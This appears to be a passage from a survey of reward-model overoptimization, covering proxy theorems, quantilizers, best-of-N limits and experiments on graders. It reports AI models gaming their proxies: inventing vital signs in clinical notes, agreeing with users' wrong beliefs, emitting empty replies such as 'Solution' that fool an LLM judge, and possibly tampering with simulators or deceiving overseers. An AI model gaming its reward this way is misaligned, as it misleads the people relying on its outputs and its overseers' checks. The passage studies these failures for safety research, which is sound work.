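The theorem only weakly supports the terabyte figure. D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, whereas the terabyte figure is the length of a full record of one outcome. If one record in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to pick one out, however long the records were. For D to reach a terabyte, safe records would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. That is conceivable, because nearly every random string of characters is gibberish. But most of those bits would then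 describe what a readable record looks like, which the agent can learn from its environment without asking anyone what they value.

### Which premise an optimist should reject

The theorem depends on several premises, and they aren't equally good targets.

Present systems plainly lack full knowledge of the environment, and Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably constrained system can do better than a useless one. But this is grounds for optimism only if systems continue to lack that knowledge, and developers are working to make them more capable.

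The theorem also assumes that human preferences are independent of what is attainable, so learning that an outcome is possible gives no evidence about whether it is good. This seems wrong for familiar outcomes, because people have built tolerable lives out of what was attainable and can usually carry on if an AI system does nothing. For outcomes that only a very capable system can reach, being attainable could just as well be a sign that an outcome is bad. Such a system would have new ways of deceiving people, and a proxy based on human approval might rate these highly. Dropping the assumption could therefore strengthen or weaken the optimist's position.

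A developer could instead leave the proxy open to revision. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the system could ask people about outcomes it is unsure of, get feedback while it acts, and learn what they want from the environment. In the simple case, if people answered after the system knew which outcomes were attainable, it would no longer need a contingency plan, and the minimum would fall from 5.5 million bits to 5.5 bits. People would still have to judge the proposed outcomes correctly, which is difficult if an agent has tampered with the simulator they use to check. The possible reduction is a good reason to keep updating objectives, but it doesn't apply to a proxy that developers set once and never update.

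Someone who wants to defend a fixed proxy should reject the premise that values are independent across outcomes. Under that premise, learning about one outcome never helps with another, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. Dropping it makes a large difference for the railway whose value depends only on single switches and pairs of switches. That value is determined by 466 numbers. If each lies between −1 and 1 and developers record it with 20 bits, the resulting 9,320-bit proxy is within 0.0005 of human value in every setting. Optimizing the proxy is therefore safe whichever settings turn out to be attainable, and developers don't need a contingency plan.

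Theorem 2 is meant to address this objection by sorting outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps in the case of the coding agent, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, where a group is either entirely attainable or entirely out of reach, p doesn't change.

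The minimum of 5.5 million bits depends mostly on that extreme case. Suppose each group contains three million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If attainability is independent within a group, the system can reach at least one outcome in the group 95% of the time, and the minimum falls to about six bits. Reality presumably lies somewhere between independence and the extreme case. But "the grid runs normally all year" covers an astronomical number of possible logs, and it is hard to believe that a highly capable agent could almost never produce any of them.

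Even so, a low minimum only removes one proof that safety is hard to achieve, and doesn't show that a proxy is safe. Theorem 2 also favors the optimist by assuming that the system knows which outcomes belong together. The coding agent's proxy violates this assumption, because it puts a grid with loosened safety limits in the same group as a healthy one. An optimist who rejects independence therefore has to claim that human values follow a pattern, that training will find it, and that it will hold in states only a powerful optimizer would reach. Grace's faces are good evidence that networks can learn complicated patterns from examples, but that evidence covers only typical faces.

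## How limiting optimization makes average agreement useful

Optimization undermines a test of average agreement by moving the system to states that used to be rare. A natural remedy is to limit how far the system may move. If no state can become much more likely than it was before, an error in a rare state stays fairly rare and does little damage on average, however badly the proxy overrates that state.

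### A cap on the density ratio

Let p be the *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each state before optimization, and let q be the distribution after optimization. Suppose developers measured the proxy's mean error, ε, under p. The *density ratio* q(x)/p(x) is the factor by which optimization changes the probability of state x. Suppose this ratio is at most C in every state.

1. The mean error grows at most C-fold, because Σ q(x)·|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ C · Σ p(x)·|g(x) − f(x)| = Cε. Expected human value under q is therefore at least E_q[g] − Cε.
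2. Let r be any other distribution that respects the same cap. If the system chooses q to get the highest expected rating that the cap allows, then E_q[g] ≥ E_r[g].
3. Line 1 also applies to r, so E_r[g] ≥ E_r[f] − Cε.

Together, these lines give E_q[f] ≥ E_r[f] − 2Cε. The proof has the same form as the proof of the 2α bound, but it requires only a mean error, which developers can estimate from samples.

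With a mean error of 0.001, the system falls short of any equally limited alternative by at most 0.02 in human value at C = 10 and 0.2 at C = 100. At C = 500 the bound is 1, the full length of the scale, so it guarantees nothing.

These figures can be halved, because only overestimates matter for q and only underestimates matter for r. The two kinds of error together make up ε, so the loss is at most Cε. This bound can't be improved. Suppose a share b of all states are worthless but rated 1, while all other states are almost perfect and rated correctly. The mean error is b, and a system that optimizes right up to the cap loses almost exactly Cb.

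Developers choose C themselves, unlike K, the density ratio in EPIC's bound on regret, but the result compares their system only with alternatives under the same cap. On the railway with 30 switches, if all settings start out equally likely, a system with C = 100 has at most a 100 in 1.07 billion chance of choosing the best one.

The penalty in RLHF also limits density ratios, but loosely. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, show that if rewards run from 0 to R and the penalty has strength β, the optimal model makes no answer more than e^(R/β) times likelier than it was under the reference model. If R = 1 and k = 1/β, this factor is e^k, which is about 22,000 at k = 10. Keeping the KL divergence low does not cap the ratios, because the divergence is an average of their logarithms. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the highest-scoring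 answers could become ten trillion times likelier with a divergence of only 0.0003.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the *quantilizer*, an agent with a built-in limit on optimization, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. If the system maximizes its winnings, it does so even if this accidentally crashes the market.

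A quantilizer ranks its options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction t of the base distribution, and picks one of those options at random in proportion to its base probability. Under the formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), options that tie at the threshold share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

Apart from such ties, the quantilizer makes every option in the top fraction 1/t times as likely as before and never picks any other option, so the cap is C = 1/t. No distribution under this cap has a higher expected rating, because the quantilizer already gives the highest-rated options as much probability as the cap allows. The bound on regret therefore applies to the quantilizer.

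*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares limited optimization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is very likely to be safe even if nobody has inspected it, whereas a thorough search might select the rotten one.

Limiting optimization can work well in the million-state world, where the proxy is wrong only about one worthless state that it rates highest. A quantilizer with t = 1% picks at random from the 10,000 states the proxy rates highest. One of these is the worthless state, and the other 9,999 have human values from about 0.891 to 0.9. Expected human value is about 0.895, because the quantilizer picks the worthless state only once in ten thousand times.

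| Top fraction t | Cap C | Chance of the worthless state | Expected human value | Bound on regret (2Cε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.855 | 0.00002 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.895 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.899 | 0.002 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.891 | 0.02 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | certain | 0 | none |

In the same world, the Boltzmann optimizer does not exceed 0.88 at any power, because its exponential weighting favours the worthless state. With a quantilizer, a state's rating matters only for whether it clears the cutoff, so a rating of 1 gives the worthless state no more probability than a rating of 0.895 would.

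### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection has a similar cap. It can only choose from the N answers the model generates, so it makes any given answer at most N times as likely as in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore closely resembles a quantilizer with t = 1%.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much human value this method can lose compared with a better policy. They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error, s², on the base model's answers. They measure how hard the better policy is to match by its *coverage*, κ, which is its average density ratio relative to the base model. For example, if the base model solves a problem correctly 2% of the time, a policy that samples only from those correct answers makes each of them 50 times as likely, so κ is 50.

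Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

κ/N + √(N·s²).

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates. If the mean squared error is 0.0001, the second term is 0.1 for N = 100 and 1 for N = 10,000.

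The square root comes from measuring squared errors. This second term is smaller than Nε if small errors are spread over many answers, but larger if a few rare answers have large errors.

Huang and colleagues also construct problems where regret grows in proportion to √N, apart from logarithms, which shows that the damage allowed by the upper bound can actually happen. They also show that for every N there is a problem where regret is at least about s^(2/3), even though some policy with low coverage does well. If s is 0.001, that lower bound is about 0.01, ten times the regret of the best possible method.

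Best-of-N does better if the comparison policy's density ratio is capped for every answer, not just on average. With N slightly above that cap, the regret of best-of-N comes close to the best achievable. But the cap can be exponentially larger than κ.

### Why no selection method escapes

Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that chooses among a model's answers using only their scores and probabilities, there is a case where it loses at least ¼·√(κ·s²) compared with a policy whose coverage is at most κ. This holds however much computation the method uses.

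Suppose, for example, that 1% of a model's answers use an unusual approach, and the reward model scores every answer at 0.5. The ordinary answers are worth 0.5, but the unusual ones may be all worth 0.6 or all worth 0.4. In both cases the mean squared error is 1% of 0.1², or 0.0001. A method that always picks unusual answers loses 0.1 if they are worse, and one that never picks them loses 0.1 if they are better. Choosing by coin toss loses 0.05 on average in either case. More computation doesn't help because the scores are the same in both cases.

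The rarer the unusual answers are, the larger the errors on them can be for the same average error. If they made up 0.04% of the model's output, their true value could be anything from 0 to 1 without raising the mean squared error above 0.0001. The solution is to make good answers more common in the base model or to learn more about the value of rare answers.

### A limit that more computation doesn't loosen

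In best-of-N, a single number determines both how much computation the system uses and how strongly it optimizes. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method they call *InferenceTimePessimism*, which works as follows:

1. Generate N answers and score them.
2. Find a threshold λ such that the quantity (score − λ)/β, counted as zero for answers below the threshold, averages 1 over the sample. This quantity is an answer's weight, and β controls how cautious the method is.
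3. Generate fresh answers one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.
4. If none of N attempts succeeds, return one more answer without selection.

An answer's weight is approximately its density ratio, so the method caps that ratio at about 1/β for scores between 0 and 1. The weight grows linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as in the Boltzmann formula. Increasing N makes the calculation more accurate but doesn't raise the cap.

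In the million-state world, picking the state with the highest proxy score from 100 random states gives an average human value of 0.891. Picking from a million lowers the average to 0.33, because the sample then contains the worthless state 63% of the time. With InferenceTimePessimism at β = 0.001, the average stays at about 0.886 however large the sample becomes.

With the right β, the method's regret is at most a constant times √(κ·s²), and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The best β is about s/√κ. Developers can estimate s, but they usually don't know κ, because it depends on how often the base model produces answers as good as those they hope for.

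Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on mathematics and chemistry questions, with a small language model and four reward models. With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers to elementary-school maths problems left accuracy 5.6% below the base model's. InferenceTimePessimism came out 0.9% above the base model, though that gain was within the margin of error. Over all 12 combinations of task and reward model, it scored higher than best-of-N in eight and slightly lower in four, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, since they report results for its best β but fixed N at 8,192. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that it avoids a collapse than that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Huang and colleagues suspect that a well-chosen N is hard to beat on these tasks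 because each answer was either right or wrong. In such tasks the two kinds of coverage are equal for the best policy, so theory predicts that best-of-N will do well.

Random noise can have a similar effect. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add noise to each score before selecting the highest, originally to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. As N grows, the method approaches the Boltzmann optimizer, and more noise means less optimizing power. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the right amount of noise brings regret within a constant factor of the minimum. In their experiments, results no longer got worse with larger N. But the necessary sample can be huge, and the right amount of noise again depends on κ, which they say makes it impossible to verify in practice.

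### Collecting judgements where optimization leads

Developers can collect judgements in the states that optimization is likely to reach, instead of keeping the system close to the states that people have judged. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) turn this into a method called *envelope sampling*. They assume developers have a cheap AI judge but can afford expert labels for only a few answers. The developers use these labels to correct the judge and then train the model against the corrected version.

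Let ρ be the distribution from which they draw the answers to label. Let D be the largest density ratio, relative to ρ, of any model along the path from the one trained on the corrected judge to the one trained on the true reward. If training follows the Boltzmann formula with power k, then

regret ≤ (k/2) · D · Var_ρ(error).

Regret here counts both true reward and the KL penalty. The last factor is the variance of the corrected judge's error on the labelled distribution. Variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every score does not change the trained model.

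If developers label the base model's typical answers, the variance may be tiny while D is enormous. The *envelope* is the choice of ρ that minimizes the largest possible D. It gives each answer a probability proportional to the highest probability that answer gets from any model optimized for a reward within a chosen distance of the current judge. To sample from the envelope, developers can train a model against the flawed judge, sample answers from it, and accept rarer answers with higher probability than common ones.

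Suppose a model can give one good answer or any of K bad ones, the judge prefers the bad ones, and labeling an answer corrects the judge on that answer only. If the bad answers together have a base probability of 3%, finding them all takes roughly 33 times (1/0.03) as many labels when sampling from the base model as when sampling from the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no other choice of ρ does substantially better than the envelope in this case.

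In a similar experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% after. Correcting the judge with 256 labels drawn from the base model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%.

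In a more realistic test, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it also rewarded notes with invented vital signs. Another AI model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions using just eight labelled notes.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
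| Judge corrected on the base model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality barely rose above its starting level. The quality scores and labels came from another language model rather than physicians. The theory also assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues admit typically can't be verified. If the judge is further off than developers assume, some of its worst errors may lie outside the region where they collect labels.

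### Optimizing a poor proxy a little

Even a proxy that would be catastrophic under unlimited optimization can be worth using if optimization is suitably limited. Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' law*. They start with a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies, whose average performance is the contemporary value, and apply the Boltzmann formula with limited optimization pressure. However few bits about human preferences the developers can provide, optimizing some proxy that uses no more than that many bits, at some pressure above zero, gives better average performance than the contemporary value.

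The theorem requires some chance that the best uninformed policies turn out to differ in quality, because otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing. It also guarantees only that *some* suitable proxy exists. A proxy that ranks outcomes in the opposite order from people, for example, does harm however weakly it is optimized.

Under the Boltzmann optimizer, some small amount of optimization increases expected human value if the proxy and human value are positively correlated under the starting distribution. This is because the rate at which expected human value changes at k = 0 equals the covariance of f and g under that distribution.

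At the railway junction, the proxy that ranks the crash highest fails this test if all four states are equally likely, but easily passes it on the human signallers' records. The table shows what happens if the system starts from those records.

| Optimizing power (k) | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.868 |
| 11 | 0.33% | 0.895 |
| 50 | 14% | 0.77 |
| 68 | 50% | 0.45 |
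| 100 | 96% | 0.04 |

Expected value peaks near k = 11, where crashes are more than three times as frequent as before. The average improves because the system makes fewer unnecessary turns, and on this scale that gain outweighs the extra crashes. Railway managers who consider a crash far worse than any number of delays would have to express this in f or set a separate limit on the chance of a crash. Goldilocks' law concerns only the average, so the amount of optimization that maximizes expected value may not be safe.

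### Trusting the base distribution

A cap limits how much harm can increase, so its safety depends on the distribution it starts from. On the signallers' records, a quantilizer with t = 1% and the crash proxy would make the original one-in-a-thousand accident a hundred times as likely, causing a crash in one run out of ten. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but a risk of harm that is acceptable in people can be too high for a base distribution when C = 100, because the cap allows that harm to become 100 times as likely.

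Testing a base distribution is far easier than testing every state. If developers want the optimized system to cause a disaster in at most 1% of cases, and C is 100, disasters must make up no more than one in 10,000 cases under the base distribution. About 30,000 random checks without a disaster would establish this with 95% confidence, whereas finding a single bad setting on the 30-switch railway took 3.2 billion checks.

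These checks work only if people can recognize a disaster when they see one and sample under the conditions in which the system will operate. For example, a signaller's habits may be safe on a quiet line but become dangerous after the railway doubles its traffic.

### Many choices in a row

Even a small risk adds up if the system keeps choosing. In the million-state world, a quantilizer with t = 1% has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the worthless state each time it chooses. After about 7,000 independent choices, there is a 50% chance that it has picked that state at least once. If that state is an irreversible disaster, the high average value of the other choices does little to make up for it.

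The cap also weakens when a system makes several decisions in a row. If each of ten decisions has a cap of 10, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times more likely than under the base distribution. A series of slightly unusual steps may then add up to a plan that people would almost never have carried out.

Developers can avoid this multiplication by applying the cap to whole plans. With C = 10, no ten-step plan then becomes more than ten times as likely. But the system performs much worse, because if the decisions are independent, only one ordinary plan in 10¹⁰ makes a top-tenth choice at every step.

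One bad choice could also remove the limit. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The cap offers some protection, since it makes building an unlimited optimizer at most C times as likely as under the base distribution. But the system needs to build one only once, so the risk again grows with the number of choices.

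### Setting the limit

*Embedded Agency* describes a quantilizer's risk setting as a knob that will "seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk, until (possibly sudden) failure". Likewise, in the quantilizer table, tightening the selection from the top 10% to the top 0.1% improves the result, but tightening it to the top 0.0001% reduces it to nothing. A developer who keeps tightening the selection until performance drops will therefore find the limit only after passing it.

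The right limit on optimization is also hard to find with other methods. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know the N beyond which best-of-N does harm, especially since this N can differ between prompts. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilizing agents whose reward signal may be wrong, leaves open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it interacts with its environment.

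But developers can find a safe limit without finding the best one. Suppose they test 30,000 random states from the million-state world and the proxy is exactly right in all of them. They can then be 95% confident that it is wrong in at most one state in 10,000, so its mean error is at most 0.0001. With C = 100, the regret is at most 0.02. The best limit in that world is about C = 700, but developers would need to know how many bad states there are to find it. Using C = 100 instead loses only about 0.003 of expected human value.

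### What a limit gives up

Being cautious sacrifices little in that world because excellent states are common there. *explained simply quantilizers*, a short online introduction, describes the general trade-off as giving up some capability for greater safety, with a percentage that people can adjust to their tolerance for risk.

The cap is a much greater limitation when people want something that hardly ever happens. Suppose one research plan in a billion under the base distribution would lead to a cure for some disease. With C = 100, the system finds such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. To make success likely, developers would have to raise C to nearly a billion, and then a one-in-a-billion disaster could also become likely. The cap applies equally to rare successes and rare disasters because the system can't distinguish them any better than its proxy does.

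Developers can reduce this drawback by improving the base distribution. If training on good examples raises a model's success rate from one in a billion to one in 50, a cap of 50 is enough. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that, on standard tasks, language models already produce good answers often enough for selection to help. This is less likely for the problems Marklund and colleagues have in mind, because nobody can demonstrate solutions to them.

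If developers optimize a little, treat the result as the new base and optimize again, the caps multiply. Two rounds with a cap of 100 allow a density ratio of 10,000 relative to the original distribution, and at that ratio the first error measurement guarantees very little. Developers can restore the guarantee by measuring the proxy's error on the new distribution before each round. Iterated RLHF does something similar by collecting fresh human comparisons on the current model's answers, though Dandapanthula and colleagues note that every round requires another batch of labels and another training run.

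## What experiments on optimizing proxies have found

How far a proxy can be optimized before it fails depends on how quickly its errors grow as optimization gets stronger. To measure that growth, researchers need to know the true value of a system's outputs at many levels of optimization, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead of people to judge the outputs.

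### A model in place of people

Gao and colleagues call the large model, which has 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. It compared pairs of chatbot answers, and they used 90,000 of its choices to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot against each small model and scored the results with the gold model. Each small model is a proxy, and the gold model's score stands in for the true value.

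The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimization, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers.

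If the best-of-N formula holds, the gold score declines slowly after its peak. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the best N were 1,000, for example, the system would have to choose among about 50 billion answers before it did worse than with no selection. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original chatbot because each training step builds on the one before.

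With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than guessing. Beyond that, more data improved the gold score. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, since it didn't measurably raise the gold score at any KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

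If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after answers become too long.

Experiments that stop at 60,000 answers are weak evidence about unlimited optimization. Taken literally, both formulas fall without limit, and Gao and colleagues refer to an unbounded loss. But they also advise caution in extrapolating, because a more capable system might actively manipulate its proxy and break the trend.

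Gao and colleagues used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during optimization. Dividing the total distance d into k equal rounds, with retraining between them, raises the final gold score by β·d·log k if α and β stay the same in every round. They left that assumption for others to test.

### Newer versions of the curve

Some newer training methods learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too, using GPT-4's preferences between answers as the measure of true value. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula. The rise and fall of true value is therefore better established than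 the exact formula.

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias looked for one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, from a different model family, had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and selected among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

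Extra data soon adds very little, because results improve roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 1.02, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion. The trend persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, growth in line with log M fits about equally well, but returns would still diminish sharply.

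Aouad and colleagues explain the rule with a simple model in which the true values of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about any other answer.
2. The best of 2M draws is typically about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average, so no method can expect to gain much more than that.
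3. A system that keeps its KL divergence at or below K can gain at most σ√(2K), whatever it knows.

If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, these limits combine to

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The paper therefore recommends increasing K in line with log(pM). This rule would help developers decide when to stop optimizing, but they don't know p. The model also assumes that a comparison gives no information about similar answers, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize, so it is a little surprising that the rule fits so well. The experiments also didn't train the chatbot. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that it had already written, and they name training and human preferences as the next things to test.

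### Small worlds with a known reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used simulated grids, trees and random environments small enough for a computer to calculate the true reward, so they needed no stand-in for it. In each environment, they drew a true reward function at random and made ten proxies by mixing it with an unrelated reward function in different proportions. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

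This figure counts every fall, however small, and some of the proxies were barely related to the true reward. It would change with the choice of worlds and mixtures, so it doesn't estimate how often developers' proxies fail. It is still good evidence that falls are common but not inevitable.

Karwowski and colleagues also explain geometrically why the true reward can rise first and fall later. For example, someone might want to get as far east as possible in a walled field but follow the instruction "go northeast". At first, every step also takes them east, until they reach a wall that runs north-northwest. Following the wall still takes them further in the northeasterly direction, so they keep going, even though they are now moving west. In the mathematical version, each point in the field represents a policy, the walls are the limits of what any policy can do, and each reward function is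 a direction. The smaller the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one, the less likely such a wall is.

If developers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward function, they can stop optimizing at the last point where reward could not be falling under any reward function within that angle of the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the team's blog post, says this can give up quite a lot of reward. One reader thought the method would stop too early to be useful. In the reader's example, a video game where Mario has to run to the right, a little optimization also makes him more likely to fall into the first pit, so a cautious system might never get past it. Another reader replied that a limit on the angle would exclude a reward function perverse enough to reward falling into pits.

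A more serious objection was that the explanation assumes the proxy is roughly right. When the British in India paid for dead snakes, people began to breed snakes, and the number of dead ones was no longer even an approximate measure of success. A member of the team replied that the angle they use to measure agreement between the proxy and the true goal gives all states and actions equal weight, whereas many real proxies look close to the true goal only under ordinary behaviour. This seems right, but it limits the method's use, because developers would have to measure agreement far outside ordinary behaviour to know the angle.

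### Answers that a computer can check

Researchers can test language models without a gold model by using questions with known correct answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. They compared this with a method they call *caution*, which penalizes unusual answers.

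Caution trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the language model's typical answers. If the network later reproduces them badly for some answer, that answer is probably unlike those it was trained on. Caution therefore subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score. It judges each answer separately, unlike the method of Huang and colleagues, which caps density ratios.

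The table gives the accuracy at the best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

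When the reward model alone was used to choose answers, adding more candidates eventually made the results worse on all three sets, and accuracy on BigBench-Hard was almost entirely lost. Caution greatly reduced this damage, even though the small network had been trained only on school maths.

On the two harder sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model's score and pick the most typical answer. The reward model was evidently a poor guide there, so the drop from 17.3% to 1.7% shows the effect of optimizing a weak proxy, not one that scores well on average. Yu and colleagues prove that caution helps in a simplified linear setting, but a wrong answer that looks typical would still not be penalized.

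### Accuracy as a predictor of results

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between that accuracy and the quality of the system a reward model produces. The size of the gap depends on how developers use the reward model.

A reward model's accuracy is a fairly good guide to its performance in best-of-N selection. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly by having them pick the one correct answer out of four. The models' scores correlated strongly with their performance in best-of-N selection. This fits the later finding by Gui and colleagues that ranking accuracy predicted failures among 32 answers.

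Training is less predictable. Malik and colleagues found that results can get much worse if the reward model and the chatbot were built from different base models, so picking the reward model with the highest benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good chatbot. One possible reason is that the benchmark's answers differ from those the chatbot writes during training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify another reason. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but training is slow unless the answers the chatbot is likely to give get clearly different scores. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of those scores to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. Rescaling the scores doesn't help if most of their range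 separates gibberish from sensible text and all sensible answers score nearly the same.

Razin and colleagues show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with a very inaccurate one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward. Accuracy can therefore be a poor predictor of training results for a reason unrelated to catastrophe. If training is slow, developers lose time and money, but the chatbot stays much as it was.

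*R-Align* (2026) studied graders that write out their reasoning before they judge. On one benchmark, their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the chatbots trained on their judgements. When the score also depended on a check of their reasoning, the correlation was 0.95. The graders' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation more likely. Still, developers often have to choose among graders with similar accuracies, and here the choice greatly affected the chatbots' quality.

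### Graders that approve empty answers

In the experiment closest to the theorems, a grader's judgments agreed well with people's on ordinary answers, but it also accepted answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, were training a language model on questions with known answers. A second language model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the correct answer and marked it right or wrong. The training collapsed. The model began to reply with fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the grader kept marking these replies right.

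Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such replies, some of them only a colon or a blank space, on many graders and five sets of questions. They also measured how well the graders agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Empty replies approved, on average | Highest rate for any reply and question set |
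|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Average agreement with people is almost useless for predicting whether a model will approve empty replies. Qwen2.5-72B agrees with people more than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B does, but it approves five times as many empty replies. The 500 ordinary answers presumably included few empty replies.

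This grader probably wasn't a catastrophic proxy under Cross and colleagues' strict definition, which doesn't count ties, because it also accepted correct answers. Training still led to the worst replies, probably because they were much easier to produce. "Solution" earned a reward on nearly every question, whereas a correct answer has to fit the question asked.

The researchers trained the last grader in the table to fix this problem. They cut 20,000 machine-written solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The new grader rejected nearly all the empty replies, including ones absent from its training data, and agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. Leaving the question out of the grader's prompt also helped. On school maths, it reduced Qwen2.5-72B's approval rate from 87.6% to zero. Asking the grader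 to reason first and taking a majority vote was unreliable, and made the results slightly worse on the same questions.

This failure was easy to notice and fairly easy to fix, but the fix covers only the kind of reply that happened to emerge in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that sound like checking one's work, might fool graders too.

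### A score that depends on how cheating counts

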